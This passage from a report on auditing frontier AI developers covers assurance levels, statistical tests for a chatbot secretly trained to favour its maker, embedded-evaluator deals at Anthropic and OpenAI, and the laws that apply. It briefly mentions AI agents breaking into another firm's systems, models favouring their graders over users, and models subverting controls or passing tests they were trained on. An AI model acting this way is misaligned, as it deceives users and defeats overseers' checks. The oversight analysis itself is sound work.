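| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access and evidence | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; written statements from the company | Most of what the company says |
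| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; part of the training data; samples of training logs; decision records; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; the training data; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
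| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the minimum for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 in the near term. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR used unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In January, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

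### Does this model favour its developer?

Suppose a company has trained its chatbot to play down lawsuits against it. At AAL-1, the auditor can run a matched control on lawsuit summaries, using a competitor's name, and count how many answers play the case down. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5 percent error rate, the auditor needs roughly this many answers about each company:

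answers = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

p is the share of answers that play down the lawsuit for the developer, and q is the share for the competitor. If p is 30 percent and q is 20 percent, the auditor needs about 290 answers about each company. If p is 25 percent instead, the auditor needs about 1,090 about each, which is still easy to collect in a few weeks.

The auditor can also check whether an earlier version of the model has the same tendency. But the company might have an innocent explanation, such as a large number of its own press releases in the training text. At AAL-1, the auditor can test that explanation against little besides the company's written statements about training.

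At AAL-2, the auditor can interview the people who wrote the instructions for grading answers and read part of the training data. Suppose the company keeps its tuning data in 40 files, and all the examples about lawsuits are in one of them. An auditor who receives ten files at random has a 25 percent chance of getting the one with the lawsuit examples. If the company chooses the ten, it can leave that file out.

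AAL-3 closes this gap by giving the auditor all the training data and the authority to look anywhere. The auditor could have another model read every tuning example, and then retrain the chatbot without the suspicious ones. The proposal also includes access to internal communications about safety and security. That might not cover a message from the marketing department asking for kinder answers, so an auditor would have to know to ask for it.

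A determined company could still add the preference in a training run that it hides from the auditor. AAL-4, the proposal's highest level, is meant to catch this by accounting for the company's computing hardware, much as arms inspectors account for nuclear material. Even then, somebody has to recognise the preference in the data, and AAL-4 is much better at establishing which training took place than at determining what the model learned from it.

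A correct finding about one model can also mislead, because companies run many models at once, including versions for particular customers, and a new system prompt can quickly change an audited model's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and findings to lapse automatically after a material change.

A more basic problem is that the proposal's risk categories do not clearly cover a chatbot that secretly favours its developer because the developer wanted it to. There are four categories: misuse by malicious people, behaviour that the developer did not intend, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. If a rogue employee or an intruder had planted the preference, it would count as sabotage, which the proposal includes under security. An auditor could also examine a deliberate preference if the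 company's own safety policy ruled it out. Otherwise, an audit could follow the plan exactly without checking for such a preference. The proposal's authors say that readers could accept the rest of the plan with a different list of risks, and covert influence would be a sensible addition.

### Independence and publication

Under the proposal, payment may not depend on the audit's results, and lead auditors may not hold shares in the company they audit. People who move between a developer and an auditor must wait before working on matters that involve their former employer. Audit firms must keep consulting separate from auditing and avoid relying on one client for much of their income. Other industries often cap one client's share at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees, which may be hard to meet with so few frontier developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay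 for the audit. Oracle, which owns part of the TikTok business whose code it helps to review, would not qualify.

Brundage and colleagues also want a separate body to inspect the auditors and withdraw credentials from bad ones. Their precedent is the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal.

The company's board and relevant executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would get a summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that the summary is fair. The public could then learn that a chatbot plays down lawsuits against its developer, but would not see the training examples. The company could correct factual errors in the draft, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the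 refusal against the company.

Some confidential auditing already happens. Anthropic showed METR its unredacted report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the reasons for them. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic's judgment alone about what was too sensitive to publish.

Auditors must also protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a small internal group can see. The companies' concern about leaks is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

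### Testing a model without copying it

Some audits can avoid handing over secrets altogether. OpenMined, which has worked on the problem since 2020, makes open-source software that lets outside researchers answer specific questions about a private AI system without seeing or copying it. With its PySyft framework, a test typically goes like this:

1. The company, as host, keeps the real model and data on its own server and gives the researcher made-up data in the same format.
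2. The researcher writes a program that answers the agreed question and tries it on the made-up data.
3. The host reads the program and decides whether to approve it.
4. The server runs the approved program on the real material.
5. The researcher receives the result and nothing else.

A program of this kind could count how often a chatbot recommended its developer's products when real users asked for buying advice, and how often it recommended a competitor's. The auditor would get both counts without reading any conversations. This is useful because customer data is often what companies are least willing to show outsiders.

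The method relies on the host to supply the model that actually serves users, provide complete data, and return the true result. The host also has to approve awkward questions as well as easy ones. Because the host sees the test before running it, the auditor must trust the host not to train the model to pass.

Secure enclaves reduce the trust needed. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. With remote attestation, described earlier for Apple's servers, the hardware can prove which program it ran. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried PySyft with enclaves on Nvidia chips, so that each side's material stayed protected from the other. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials have involved only small systems that customers were not using. An enclave does not verify that the host loaded an honest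 dataset, or require the host to accept a question.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to embed evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

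Anthropic's agreement with METR followed on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. The terms for two of OpenAI's four assessors, announced a month later, are much narrower.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
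| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, approved employees | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on any request for more |
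| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

METR's access would be good enough for a serious search for covert influence. Anthropic withholds the architecture, but this matters little because architecture does not show what a model has learned. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction but cannot reveal what the redacted passage contained.

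Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI has so far not kept Altman's promise of employee-like access. Transluce, one of its assessors, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

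The rules on conversations with staff are the most serious limit on auditing for covert influence, because deliberate choices are often easier to learn about from people than from files. Apollo cannot publish what an employee said unless it can independently confirm the statement or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. thezvi quotes both terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager asked for kinder answers about the company. If no document confirms this and OpenAI won't attest to it, the public might learn only that Apollo had been unable to use an interview.

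Two other organisations work with OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

### Whether anyone has audited for hidden values

No published audit with inside access appears to have tested a commercial model for values or loyalties that its developer planted. METR's list of its publications up to 5 November 2026 includes reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but none of the titles mentions hidden values or loyalties. This evidence is incomplete, because a report can contain more than its title suggests and other auditors may have done such work.

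Apollo Research's project at OpenAI addresses a closely related problem. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. A model that OpenAI had secretly trained to favour OpenAI could pass all of these tests, because it would be doing what its developer wanted. The project is more likely to detect a loyalty planted by an employee or an intruder.

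Earlier joint work by the two organisations measured whose preferences a model follows. As reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever was grading them over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. This tendency is a side effect of training, but the same kind of measurement could test whether a model favours its developer's interests over a user's.

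CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi for political slant did not involve access to the developers' training data or staff.

### What audit laws cover

All the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, argue that governments should require audits by professional auditors and oversee the auditors. They imagine an insurer that advertises the fairest possible rates but charges customers in certain parts of town more. External tests reveal the difference, and an auditor with access to the insurer's systems then traces it to outdated accident data. Inside access also helps the company in such a case, because the auditor can show that the bias was unintentional.

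The European AI Act allows something similar for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the European Commission may evaluate a model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and require technical access, including to source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

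The Act does not mention loyalties, but it covers part of the problem. Annex XI requires technical documentation that explains the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is designed to optimise for. A developer that trained a model to favour the developer's own interests would have to disclose this to the Commission on request or supply misleading documents. The EU's code of practice also treats harmful manipulation of large populations as a systemic risk. A strong slant in political answers might qualify, while a mild preference for the developer's own products probably would not.

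American state laws concentrate on safety. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Covert influence would rarely reach these thresholds. Illinois has chosen annual audits, starting in 2028, and California has chosen a registry of auditors. A registry helps people find auditors but does not by itself specify what to test, and an annual audit covers covert values only if the standard it uses does. Brundage and colleagues observed in January that existing rules contain few substantive standards and generally just require companies to have safety and security policies, so an audit against such a policy would not check for a planted loyalty that the policy left out.

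### Trade secrets and trade agreements

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Weights, training data and grading instructions can qualify. Trade secret status usually affects who may see the material more than whether an authority can demand it. The AI Act, for example, obliges the Commission to keep source code and trade secrets confidential, but does not let a provider refuse an evaluation because of them. In a voluntary audit, by contrast, the auditor's access depends on the contract.

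US law protects employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official in order to report a suspected violation of the law. The provision does not mention outside auditors. It also may not protect an employee who reports a political slant, because the slant may be legal.

Trade agreements can also limit what governments may demand from foreign developers. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) stops each country from demanding access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software that belongs to someone from another member. It makes an exception for regulators and courts that need the code for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding, provided they protect it from disclosure. Canada therefore could not make OpenAI hand over its source code before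 selling ChatGPT there, but a Canadian regulator investigating a suspected bias could ask for it. It is less clear whether a routine audit of every developer would be specific enough for this exception.

The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, has a similar but narrower rule. It covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure, and it lets companies agree to share code in commercial contracts. The agreement has no matching exception for regulators, though a government could try to rely on its general exceptions.

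Neither rule mentions weights or training data. The wording gives little support to a developer who argues that weights are part of the software. Both agreements exclude government purchasing from these rules, so an agency can make access to code a condition of a contract.

### Skills, pay and adverse findings

To find out whether a model favours its developer, an audit team needs people who can design matched tests, search training data and work with a model's activations. It also needs someone who knows the developer's business well enough to recognise what would favour it, and someone who can question a reluctant manager. AuditBench showed how easily an investigator can find the right clue and fail to recognise its significance. Brundage and colleagues doubt that one organisation will have every skill, and suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists from law, accounting and security firms.

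Such people are scarce, and many of the experts hold shares in the companies they would have to audit. The proposal would let some of these shareholders help with narrow technical tasks, and would also train academics as auditors. The shortage could get worse if the companies stop evaluators from working inside two of them at the same time, which is one of the measures under discussion, according to the Reuters report.

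Outside investigators can face more material than they have time to review themselves. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site in total to investigate OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems in July. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The investigators could start from a known event, which auditors searching for a hidden preference would not have.

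Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The proposal's estimate for a high-level audit is several million dollars a year, so that money could pay for a few, but METR has many other plans for it.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees are probably a small part of its income. The joint business is the greater concern, because a harsh report could damage a product that both companies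 sell.

Reviewers can publish some adverse findings. METR has reported new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. But METR (2026) disclosed that the post about its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. Transluce controls the text of its upcoming report, subject to redactions. If it finds a problem in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

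People who help auditors also take risks. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.
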